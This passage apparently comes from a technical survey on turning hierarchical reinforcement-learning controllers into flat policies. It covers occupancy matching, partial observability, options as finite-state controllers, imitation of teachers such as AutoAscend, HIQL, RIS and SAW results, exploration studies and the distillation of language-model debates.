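The discount factor matters as well. The probability of moving right is $1/(1+\gamma^2)$, which is 0.8 for $\gamma=0.5$ and about 0.505 for $\gamma=0.99$.

### The best possible return

Matching the original policy's return is rarely the final aim. In a fully observed, finite, discounted problem, a single deterministic Markov policy achieves the highest possible return from every state. RL Theory proves this in two parts, using the occupancy theorem in the second.

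The first part considers only Markov policies. Let $v(s)$ be the highest return that any of them can reach from $s$, possibly with a different policy for each state. Now take the policy that picks, in every state, an action with the highest value of

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Following this policy for one step and then collecting $v$ is worth at least $v(s)$ in every state $s$. Repeating this step can't lower the value, and in the limit the agent follows the policy forever. The policy's return is therefore at least $v(s)$ in every state, and by the definition of $v$ it can't be more.

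The second part shows that no history-dependent policy has a return above $v$. For any such policy and any starting state $s$, the occupancy theorem gives a Markov policy with the same return from $s$, which is at most $v(s)$. This Markov policy may depend on $s$, but the policy from the first part does at least as well from every starting state.

Maximizing return in such a problem therefore doesn't require a hierarchy, but the optimal policy may behave very differently from the controller. If the shuttle earns 1 for each step in B, the best policy always moves right in M and never goes back to A. Starting from A, it makes 4.26 discounted visits to B, compared with the controller's 2.36.

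A side condition can make randomness necessary. Suppose the shuttle should be in B as much as possible but must also make at least 2 discounted visits to A. Always moving right fails this condition because the shuttle visits A only at the start, and always moving left means it never visits B. Under a Markov policy that moves right with probability 0.765, the shuttle meets the condition and makes 3.26 visits to B. By the occupancy theorem, no controller with memory can do better, because both totals depend only on the occupancy measure.

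### What the copy keeps and loses

In each state, the copy takes only actions that the original might take there. So if the original never drives through a certain cell, neither does the copy. If the environment has finitely many states and the original is certain to finish eventually, the copy is too, because the original has some route to the end from every state it visits, and the copy follows each step of that route with positive probability.

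The memoryless copy can miss deadlines that the original policy meets. The original shuttle gets from A to B in exactly two steps. The copy takes 3.62 steps on average, and 1.8% of shuttles still haven't arrived after ten steps.

The spread of returns also changes. With a reward of 1 for each step in B, the original policy earns 2.36 in every run from A. The memoryless copy earns the same on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.69.

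This matters when the aim is something other than a high average. Suppose an agent earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, then enters a room where it can take 1 for certain or gamble for 0 or 2, also with equal probability. It needs a total of at least 2. An upper level that picks "play safe" after earning 1 and "gamble" after earning 0 succeeds with probability 3/4. A Markov policy's choice in the room can't depend on the earlier reward, so it succeeds with probability 1/2 however it chooses. The expected total is 1.5 under all of these policies.

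Lepel and Barakat (2024) study a large family of such aims in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*. The family is based on cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and overestimate the probability of rare events. With suitable settings, the model also covers variance and several measures of tail risk. Lepel and Barakat prove that for some of these aims, no policy based only on state and time is optimal.

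However, the agent doesn't need its whole history to match the distribution of the final total reward under any policy. The current state, the time and the total reward so far are enough if the number of steps is fixed and rewards depend only on the state and action. This follows from the theorem of Derman and Strauch if we treat the running total as part of the state. A policy that uses this larger state and the time can then match the probability of every total at every time step.

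Even so, the trajectories can differ. For example, the shuttle starts in A or B with equal probability and earns 1 for each step in B. On its first visit to M, its total is 0 if it started in A and 1 if it started in B, so a policy that uses the total picks the correct direction. On the second visit, the total is 1 in both cases, so the policy picks a direction at random with equal probability. The shuttle therefore turns back half the time, but the distribution of the total is still correct at every step.

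### Rewards for completed crossings

Occupancy equivalence applies only to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the shuttle instead earns 1 for each completed crossing, where a crossing is a move from M into the end cell it did not visit last. The original policy completes a crossing on every visit to M.

Consider a Markov policy that moves right in M with probability $p$. In the long run, a shuttle in M came from A with probability $1-p$ and then completes a crossing with probability $p$. It came from B with probability $p$ and completes a crossing with probability $1-p$. The number of crossings per visit is therefore

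$$2p(1-p)\le\tfrac12.$$

The copy for a start in A, with $p=0.5525$, comes close to this limit at 0.494. With $\gamma=0.9$, its return from A is 2.39, compared with 4.74 for the original. The best Markov policy, with $p=0.559$, also has a return of 2.39 after rounding.

None of this contradicts the theorem on optimal policies, because the reward depends on the last end cell, which the state doesn't include. If we add the last end cell to the state, the reward becomes an ordinary one, and the original behaviour becomes a Markov policy on the larger state. An agent can get the same result by using a reward machine's state as memory.

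### When the agent sees only part of the state

The larger state helps only if the agent can observe all of it. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), several states may produce the same observation. Occupancy matching can then fail, because the formula $d(s,a)/d(s)$ may give different action probabilities for two states that the agent cannot tell apart.

Suppose the shuttle that carries parcels from A to B starts loaded in A and earns 1 each time it moves from M to B with a parcel. If the agent can see the load, the exact Markov copy delivers a parcel on every second visit to M. Its discounted return is 2.62 with $\gamma=0.9$.

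Suppose the load is hidden, so the agent sees only the cell. The hierarchical controller still earns 2.62, because its options "to B" and "to A" use only the cell. A memoryless policy must use the same probability $p$ in M whether the shuttle is loaded or empty. In the long run, the shuttle is loaded with probability $1-p$ and delivers with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most once in four visits to M. The highest discounted return for such a policy is 1.46, at $p\approx0.617$.

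Randomness helps here, unlike in the fully observed problem. A shuttle that always moves right in M earns 0.9 for its first delivery and then keeps returning to B empty, while one that always moves left earns nothing. The best memoryless policy is stochastic, but it earns little more than half as much as a controller with one bit of memory.

### Options as finite-state controllers

Both directions of translation between options and finite-state controllers matter under partial observation. Steckelmacher and colleagues describe a controller by three functions. The function $\psi(n,a)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in memory node $n$, $\eta(n,x,n')$ gives the probability of moving from node $n$ to node $n'$ on observing $x$, and $\eta^0(x,n)$ gives the probability of starting in node $n$. With one node for each pair of observation and option, such a controller can copy a set of options:

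$$\psi\big((x,o),a\big)=\pi_o(a\mid x),\quad\eta\big((x,o),x',(x',o')\big)=\kappa(o'\mid x',o),\quad\eta^0\big(x,(x,o)\big)=\mu(o\mid x).$$

Nodes with the same future can merge. The shuttle has four reachable cell-option pairs but needs only two nodes. The node "right" stays active in M and switches to "left" in B, and the node "left" stays active in M and switches to "right" in A.

For the other direction, Steckelmacher and colleagues use their options, whose initiation sets depend on the option that has just ended. They create one option $\langle n',n\rangle$ for every ordered pair of nodes. Each option takes a single action, drawn with probabilities $\psi(n,\cdot)$, and then ends. It can start only after an option whose second node is $n'$, and the policy over options then picks it with probability $\eta(n',x,n)$. One more option per node covers the first step. The most recent option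 therefore identifies the controller's current node, and the sequence of actions has the same distribution as under the controller.

This construction turns a controller with $K$ nodes into $K^2+K$ options, or 110 for ten nodes. Steckelmacher and colleagues expect far fewer in practice, because useful options last longer than one step. The policy over options doesn't receive the last option as an input, so the only memory comes from restricting which options may follow which.

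### Three tasks that need memory

The experiments use between 2 and 16 options. In most of them, a single network receives the observation and the name of the current option, then chooses the next action or option and whether to end the current one. The training signal is the discounted return from each step, regardless of option changes. In effect, the agent trains a flat controller that also stores the name of the current option.

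In the first task, a two-wheeled robot fetches objects from a green and a blue terminal and brings them to a base called the root. It has no gripper, so it only pretends to carry them. Each terminal starts with 2 to 4 objects. The robot receives a reward of 2 for reaching a terminal that still has objects and -2 for reaching an empty one. Reaching an empty terminal also refills the other. An episode ends after two or three visits to an empty terminal. The robot can read whether a terminal is empty only when it stands in front of it, and each trip takes almost a hundred primitive actions, so back at the root it has to remember what it last read.

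The robot has twelve predefined options, four each for the root, the green terminal and the blue terminal. The four options for driving to the root differ only in name. The robot can use one after visiting a full green terminal, another after an empty green one, and so on, so the names serve only as memory. A flat copy that merged options with the same internal policy would lose this memory.

An expert policy that stays with one terminal until it is empty and then switches earns 10 on average. The robot learned to match this policy with the restricted initiation sets, but did not learn the task with ordinary options. An LSTM that chose among the same options also succeeded but needed more than twice as many episodes. The learning curves come from a simulator, which the researchers checked against two runs of 1,000 episodes on the real robot.

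In the second task, the agent copies a text of 20 to 30 letters, one letter at a time. The letters B and D always come in pairs, and the agent must write each pair only once. When it sees a B, it can't tell whether it is the first or second of the pair. The agent has two options whose behavior is not specified in advance, and it may not choose the second option twice in a row. It learned to use the second option to skip the first letter of a pair and the first option to copy everything else. Without the restriction, it copied every letter. The LSTM repeatedly learned good policies and then lost them.

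Someone still has to choose the restrictions, but they don't need to be carefully designed. With 16 options, each able to follow a random half of the others, the agents did well on average, although several runs took longer.

The third task is a maze with three junctions on the way to each of eight exits. Three bits, shown one at a time in the first three steps, indicate the correct exit. Each step gives a reward of −0.1 and the correct exit gives 10, so a perfect agent earns 8.2. An agent that ignores the bits and walks straight to an exit earns $10/8-1.8=-0.55$ on average. The researchers supplied 14 options, one for each possible memory of the first one, two or three bits.

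With restrictions on the order of its 14 options, the agent consistently learned the optimal policy. With only 8 or 4 of the options, it did worse, but still better than an agent with all 14 and no restrictions, even though the agent with 4 options could reach only half of the exits. The LSTM needed more than 100,000 episodes to become optimal.

These results, all averages over 20 runs, mix two effects. An LSTM can store the necessary information, so its slower progress is due to difficulty in learning. More training would not help the robot with ordinary options, because it makes a new choice at the root, where it has no usable information to distinguish the cases.

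### Automata as external memory

The memory can also be stored outside both the options and the policy. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a *subgoal automaton*, which tracks its progress much as a reward machine does. Each transition between the automaton's states has a condition on observable events. One state means that the agent has completed the task, and another means that it has failed.

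For the task "go to B, then return to A", the automaton has a starting state, a state for "has been to B" and a final state. In M, the shuttle moves right in the starting state and left after it has been to B, and finishes in four steps. A memoryless policy that moves right with probability $p$ needs $2/p+2/(1-p)$ steps on average, which is at least 8.

ISA learns the automaton while the agent learns to act. The agent starts with an automaton and records the events of each episode. Whenever the automaton misclassifies a recording, for example by treating a completed task as unfinished, a logic-programming system searches for a new automaton that fits all the recordings so far. The procedure guarantees an automaton with the fewest possible states. In gridworlds and tasks with continuous states, the agents earned about as much reward on average as agents with hand-written automata.

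Like a stored record of the shuttle's last end cell, an automaton's state depends only on observed events, so it doesn't record which option an upper level chose. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and mail in either order, and an upper level that chooses at random has just picked coffee. Until the robot reaches one of them, the automaton stays in its starting state, just as it would if the upper level had picked mail. To follow the choice through, a flat copy must store it as well as the automaton's state.

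## Training a flat policy from a hierarchical one

Computing the occupancy-matching policy requires knowing the environment's transition probabilities and solving a linear system with one unknown for every state-option pair. This is rarely practical when the controller is made of large neural networks or is a long hand-written program. It is easier to run the controller, record what it does, and train a flat policy on the recordings. The hierarchical controller is called the *teacher* and the flat policy the *student*.

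### What a student learns from states alone

Suppose the recordings contain states and primitive actions but no option names, and the student's action probabilities depend only on the current state. Training minimises the log loss

$$-\sum_{s,a}n(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the total weight of the recorded steps in which the teacher took action $a$ in state $s$. In each state, the loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher's frequencies, so $\pi(a\mid s)=n(s,a)/\sum_{a'}n(s,a')$. The running option drew each of these actions. With enough data, the frequencies therefore approach

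$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_o w(o\mid s)\,\pi_o(a\mid s),$$

where $w(o\mid s)$ is the share of the weight in $s$ that comes from steps with option $o$ running. The student learns the average of the options' actions, and the weights determine which average.

If a step at time $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, the student is the occupancy-matching policy and has the teacher's expected return. Equal weights generally give a different policy. For the shuttle that starts in A, a long recording contains as many left moves as right moves in M, so a student trained with equal weights moves right with probability 0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, it makes 2.13 discounted visits to B, compared with the teacher's 2.36. Weighting the same recording by $0.9^t$ raises the probability to 0.5525 and removes the difference in visits.

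The log loss also measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's. Let $\pi_T(a\mid h)$ be the teacher's action probabilities after history $h$ and $\pi_S(a\mid h)$ the student's. The environment contributes the same factors to both trajectory distributions, so they cancel in the ratio, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_t\mathbb E_T\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_S(a_t\mid h_t)}\right].$$

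The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. The right side is the student's expected log loss over an episode minus the lowest loss any policy could have. A student with no excess loss is therefore trajectory-equivalent to the teacher.

In M, the shuttle's student has an excess loss of one bit per visit. More training data cannot reduce this loss, because the student lacks the information required to match the teacher. A student with enough memory can still drift from the teacher through small errors. If it picks a deterministic teacher's action with probability 0.999 at each step, it copies a whole 3,000-step episode about 5% of the time, though it may complete the task far more often.

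### Option labels and recurrent students

If the recordings include option labels, the student can learn each option's policy separately, but during use it has to predict the labels itself. If it samples a new label at every step based only on the current state, its action probabilities are the same as those of the student trained without labels. If it predicts the next label from both the current state and the previous label, it can learn the label update $\kappa$ and copy the teacher exactly.

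A recurrent student doesn't need option labels. Its loss is lowest when it infers the running option from the history, and a policy that does this already reproduces the hierarchical policy's behavior exactly. Labels can't lower that minimum, but they may make it easier to approach.

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tested whether they do. NetHack is a dungeon game that can last tens of thousands of moves. The teacher was AutoAscend, a hand-written program that won the 2021 NetHack Challenge. It has eleven strategies, such as fighting monsters and exploring, and a controller that chooses which one supplies the next action. The researchers modified the program to log the active strategy and recorded about 110,000 games, totalling 3.2 billion steps.

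Both students used an LSTM. The first learned only the actions. The second also learned from labels to predict the active strategy, and its prediction selected one of eleven modules, each of which chose actions for one strategy. Neither student received the strategy labels during play. In held-out games, the second student's mean score was 40% higher than the first's, and its median score was 50% higher. Enlarging the first student's output network gave no improvement, so the gain did not come from the second student's extra parameters.

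Memory also helped in a later design, where a transformer received an LSTM's summary of the whole game. The score fell substantially when the researchers removed that summary. The summary may have helped the transformer track the strategy, but it may also have supplied game state that the screen leaves out. All the students scored far below AutoAscend, and Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that more data alone would not close the gap. They compared game scores, which don't measure how closely a student followed the program's behaviour.

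### HIQL and subgoals during use

Imitation trains a flat policy to copy the teacher's choices as they are. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where a policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ must reach any given goal $g$, researchers have instead tried to identify why hierarchical agents perform well and to train a flat policy with the same advantage.

The hierarchical agent in this work is HIQL, from Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*. It learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without acting in the environment. Training has three parts:

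1. Learn a value function $V(s,g)$ that estimates the return from $s$ when each step costs 1 until the agent reaches $g$. This part needs only recorded states, not actions.
2. Train a high-level policy to propose a subgoal $k$ steps ahead. It imitates the states that the recorded trajectories reached after $k$ steps, with more weight on those that increased $V(\cdot,g)$ most.
3. Train a low-level policy to reach such subgoals. It imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that increased the value with respect to the subgoal.

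Both policies come from the same value function $V$, so the hierarchy adds no knowledge about which states are close to the goal. It helps by making comparisons easier. When the goal is far away, one step in the wrong direction changes the value only slightly because the agent can correct it, and small errors in $V$ can hide the difference. Two subgoals many steps apart differ more in value, and value estimates are more accurate for a nearby subgoal.

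Park and colleagues work this out for an agent on a line with the goal $T$ steps to the right. They assume that the error in each value estimate is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the true distance. An agent that compares the two neighbouring cells directly moves the wrong way with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right),$$

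where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An agent that first picks a subgoal $k$ steps to the left or right, then a step towards it, errs with probability at most

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{(T/k)^2+1}}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{k^2+1}}\right).$$

With $T=100$, $k=10$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the first agent errs 44% of the time and the second at most 16%. Assuming independent errors favours the second agent, because a neural network tends to make similar errors in neighbouring cells, and these partly cancel when the cells are compared directly. Park and colleagues acknowledge that errors may not be independent when the value function is smooth.

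The second agent in this analysis picks a new subgoal at every step, so it is polling. For a fixed goal and fixed value estimates, both agents are Markov policies that differ only in how they use those estimates.

HIQL guided a simulated four-legged robot through a large maze in 88% of attempts, compared with 51% for a flat policy trained on the same data. A two-level agent whose subgoals were only one step ahead succeeded in 49%, so a second level alone did not help. In a different maze game, when goals were at least 50 steps away in unfamiliar mazes, 60% of HIQL's actions matched the optimal ones, compared with 48% of the flat policy's.

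### Imagined subgoals

Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021) had already used subgoals only for training in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*. Their method builds on the observation that an action that is good for reaching a point halfway to the goal is usually also good for reaching the goal. If the policy can already reach the halfway point, the way it acts to get there can guide how it should act for the more distant goal.

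The method, RIS, trains a high-level policy $\pi^H$ to propose subgoals $w$ with a low value of

$$\max\big(|V(s,w)|,\;|V(w,g)|\big).$$

Since each step gives a reward of −1, $|V|$ serves as a distance, and minimising the longer of the two legs favours the midpoint. If the goal is 8 steps away, a subgoal 2 steps along the path scores 6 and the midpoint scores 4. An additional term keeps the proposed subgoals close to states the agent has visited, because the value function can be badly wrong about impossible states.

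RIS then averages the policy's actions over these subgoals,

$$\pi^{\text{prior}}(a\mid s,g)=\mathbb E_{w\sim\pi^H(\cdot\mid s,g)}\big[\pi'(a\mid s,w)\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is a slowly updated copy of the policy. This is the Markov policy of a controller that redraws its subgoal at every step. The flat policy maximises its estimated return minus a penalty proportional to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{prior}})$. As it learns to reach more distant states, it provides guidance for goals that are further away still. The finished policy receives only the state and the final goal.

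In four simulated mazes, RIS often learned to solve the hardest start and goal pairs in fewer than 500,000 steps of experience. The same kind of agent without subgoals failed on these pairs, though it learned to reach many nearer goals. LEAP, a method that plans a sequence of subgoals during use, made progress but learned more slowly. When Chane-Sane and colleagues replaced the learned midpoints with ones from a path planner, RIS learned faster, which suggests that the benefit came from good subgoals.

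RIS trains the high-level policy and the flat policy together, so the flat policy has no finished hierarchical controller to copy. The penalty pulls the flat policy towards the average but doesn't force it to match. The tests measured success rates, which the flat policy can raise by departing from that average.

### Where HIQL's advantage comes from

Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, wanted a flat policy that performs as well as HIQL offline. They first tested whether clearer value comparisons explain its success. They trained a flat policy that used HIQL's subgoals to judge the recorded actions: an action counted as good if it brought the agent closer to the proposed subgoal. On the *antmaze-large-navigate* dataset, in which a four-legged robot crosses a large maze, the success rates were:

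| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One-step baseline, which judges actions by the final goal | 16% |
| Flat policy that judges actions by subgoals | 55% |
| HIQL, with subgoals in the original state space | 90% |

Better judgements about actions therefore closed 39 percentage points of the 74-point gap between the baseline and HIQL. To explain the rest, Zhou and Kao looked at the actions available for training. HIQL's low-level policy learns from subgoals that the recorded trajectory reached a few steps later, so the recorded action is often a good way to get there. When a network proposes the subgoal, the recorded action may lead somewhere else. The training statistics support this explanation, since the recorded actions had a much lower average advantage for the flat policy than for HIQL.

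A learner that can only reweight recorded actions needs data that contains good actions. Training on nearby goals supplies such actions, and HIQL then reaches distant goals by giving its low-level policy a series of nearby subgoals.

### Subgoal advantage-weighted bootstrapping

Zhou and Kao's method, subgoal advantage-weighted policy bootstrapping (SAW), moves this last step from use into training. It has three stages:

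1. Learn a value function $V(s,g)$, as HIQL does.
2. Train a subpolicy $\pi^{\text{sub}}(a\mid s,w)$ on subgoals from the near future of the same recorded trajectory. The number of steps ahead is 25 for moving through mazes and 10 for handling objects.
3. Train the flat policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,g)$ on states, actions and subgoals from the data, combined with final goals, to maximise

$$\mathbb E\big[u\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,g)-v\,D\big].$$

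Here $D=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^{\text{sub}})$ measures how much the flat policy's action probabilities for the final goal $g$ differ from the subpolicy's for the subgoal $w$. The weights are $u=e^{\alpha A(s,a,g)}$ and $v=e^{\beta A(s,w,g)}$, where $A$ is an advantage and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants.

The first term trains the flat policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that increase the value with respect to the final goal. The second trains it to act as the subpolicy would for subgoal $w$. The weight of this second term depends on $A(s,w,g)=V(w,g)-V(s,g)$, the progress towards the goal from reaching $w$. With $\beta=3$, a subgoal whose advantage is larger by 1 gets about 20 times the weight.

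This weight replaces the network that proposes subgoals in HIQL and RIS. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a subgoal given that it lies on a good route is proportional to its frequency in the data times a factor that measures how good it is. SAW therefore samples subgoals from the data and applies this factor as a weight. After training, the agent uses only $\pi_\theta$, which has no subgoal, clock or second level.

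Even a perfectly trained SAW policy may differ from a controller that draws a new subgoal at every step. SAW's objective measures the divergence between the flat policy and one subpolicy at a time. The policy that minimises a weighted sum of these divergences is a normalised geometric average of the subpolicies' probabilities, whereas drawing a new subgoal at every step gives their arithmetic average.

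Suppose two equally good subgoals lie on either side of a pillar. The subpolicy for the left subgoal goes left with probability 0.8 and straight ahead with probability 0.2, and the subpolicy for the right subgoal goes right with probability 0.8 and straight ahead with probability 0.2. Redrawing the subgoal gives left 40% of the time, right 40% and straight ahead 20%. The second term of SAW's objective, taken alone, is best when the policy always goes straight ahead, because that is the only action both subpolicies take. The first term can correct this. RIS avoids the problem by averaging the subpolicies before computing the divergence.

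### Results on 20 datasets

Zhou and Kao tested SAW on 20 datasets from seven environments, with five pairs of start and goal for each. The robots range from a point that slides through a maze to a humanoid, and some tasks involve moving cubes or opening drawers with a robot arm. In seven of the datasets the agent sees images. The table gives success rates for a selection:

| Dataset | One-step baseline | HIQL | SAW |
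|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large | 16% | 91% | 90% |
| antmaze-giant | 0% | 65% | 73% |
| humanoidmaze-large | 2% | 49% | 46% |
| humanoidmaze-giant | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| scene (drawers, windows, buttons) | 42% | 38% | 63% |
| visual-antmaze-giant | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| visual-scene | 25% | 49% | 47% |

SAW had a higher average than HIQL on 14 of the 20 datasets and was never more than 3 percentage points below it. One of its largest gains was on the single-cube task, where it reached 72% to HIQL's 15%, but only with value-learning settings chosen for that task. With the usual settings it reached 32%. On *visual-antmaze-giant*, another flat method, based on contrastive learning, outperformed SAW, reaching 47%.

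SAW reached 35% on the *humanoidmaze-giant* tasks, which can take up to 3,000 steps. No earlier method had exceeded 12%. HIQL has to propose subgoals for a humanoid whose state has 69 dimensions, so it compresses them to a short list of numbers. In the giant mazes, HIQL failed without this compression, but SAW did worse when its subpolicy used the compressed subgoals. The bottleneck seems to be proposing subgoals, which SAW avoids, so its result does not show that two levels are a handicap in long tasks.

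SAW takes its subgoals from a fixed number of steps ahead in the data, which is a weakness when the recorded agent took an inefficient route. A state 25 steps later may then be reachable in only ten, and SAW never trains on the more distant subgoals that a better agent could reach in 25. Zhou and Kao expect methods that generate subgoals to do better on such data.

These experiments compare the performance of SAW and HIQL but not the routes they take. SAW learns from the same data as HIQL and trains a similar subpolicy, but it never observes HIQL acting. Their success rates on *antmaze-large* are 90% and 91%, but the two agents could still succeed on different attempts and take different paths.

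### How far better exploration closes the gap

HIQL and SAW learn from fixed data. In the more common *online* setting, an agent gathers its own experience, and a hierarchy may help it both find better experience and learn more from it. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) separated these effects in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks. As in the earlier tests of HIRO, the hierarchical agents did well and ordinary flat agents made almost no progress.

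In HIRO, the manager chose a new goal every ten steps and learned from ten-step stretches of experience. The researchers varied these two intervals separately. All learning intervals longer than one step worked about equally well. Choosing goals less often while gathering experience helped on three of the four tasks, but even a manager that chose a new goal at every step made some progress.

They next trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, taking 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own. The shadow agent learned from rewards and did not imitate HIRO's actions. It used *multi-step rewards*, updating its value estimates from the sum of several rewards instead of one. With three-step rewards, it performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the maze. The hierarchy was therefore useful mainly as a source of experience that a flat policy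 could learn from.

Finally, the researchers removed the learned upper level. *Explore & Exploit* trains one flat policy to earn reward and another to reach random goals, and switches between them at random every few steps. *Switching Ensemble* switches in the same way among five policies that are all trained to earn reward. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse than HIRO when the robot had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse when it had to push an obstacle out of the way. Training with multi-step rewards but without this kind of exploration gave almost no progress.

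While gathering experience, these agents still follow one policy for several steps, and they do better than when they switch at every step. An exact copy of their exploratory behaviour would need a memory of which policy is running. The agents have no upper level that learns which policy to choose.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helps on these tasks largely by improving exploration. They limit the conclusion to controllers with fixed intervals and to the tasks they tried, and they did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks.

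In *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, De Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022) compared hierarchical and flat agents that store values in tables, excluding differences in exploration and generalisation. Their hierarchical agents treat each state they reach as if an upper level had chosen it as the goal a few steps earlier. An upper level can then pass value directly from the later state to the earlier one, skipping the actions in between. This alone improved performance over comparable flat agents. The result weakens the claim that multi-step rewards provide everything a hierarchy adds to learning, although tables and simulated robots are very different settings.

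Zhou and Kao object more directly that exploration can't be the whole explanation. Offline agents do not explore, and HIQL learns its value function from single steps, without multi-step rewards. Yet on *antmaze-large*, HIQL succeeded in 91% of attempts, while the one-step baseline, which learns its values in the same way, succeeded in 16%. The two results are compatible, because flat agents benefited from better experience online and from training on nearby goals offline. In both cases, most of the gap closed even though the finished policy had only one level.

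### Distilling a debate between language models

Several copies of a language model can solve a problem together by criticising one another's answers, but this multiplies the computation required. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained single models on the results of such debates. This is a looser case of flattening because no upper level assigns subtasks, but it still replaces several interacting parts with one policy.

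Each debate usually has five copies. Every copy writes out its reasoning, then revises it after reading the others'. The researchers kept reasoning that led to the correct answer and favoured cases in which a copy had corrected an earlier mistake. They then trained smaller models in three ways. The first was to imitate the reasoning and the answer, and the second was to imitate several different solutions to each problem. In the third, a separate model scored each step of the smaller model's own reasoning, and reinforcement learning trained the smaller model to score higher.

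The trained models scored 4.8% higher on average than single models without this training and slightly lower than the full debate. Scoring individual steps gave the most consistent gains. The average gain was 4% to 6% on the kinds of problem used in training and 1% to 3% on other kinds. In a pilot study, models trained on final answers alone generalised poorly.

Luo and colleagues' objective trains the student to write out its reasoning and then give an answer that depends on that text. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the text serves as memory, and the student is a history-dependent policy. This differs from their description of the student as carrying out critique and revision within "a single forward pass", meaning one run through the network. The training removes the other debaters, but any plan or correction that the student writes down remains in its context. The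 main experiments measure answer accuracy, and a student can match the debate's accuracy without making the same mistakes or revising its answer at the same points.
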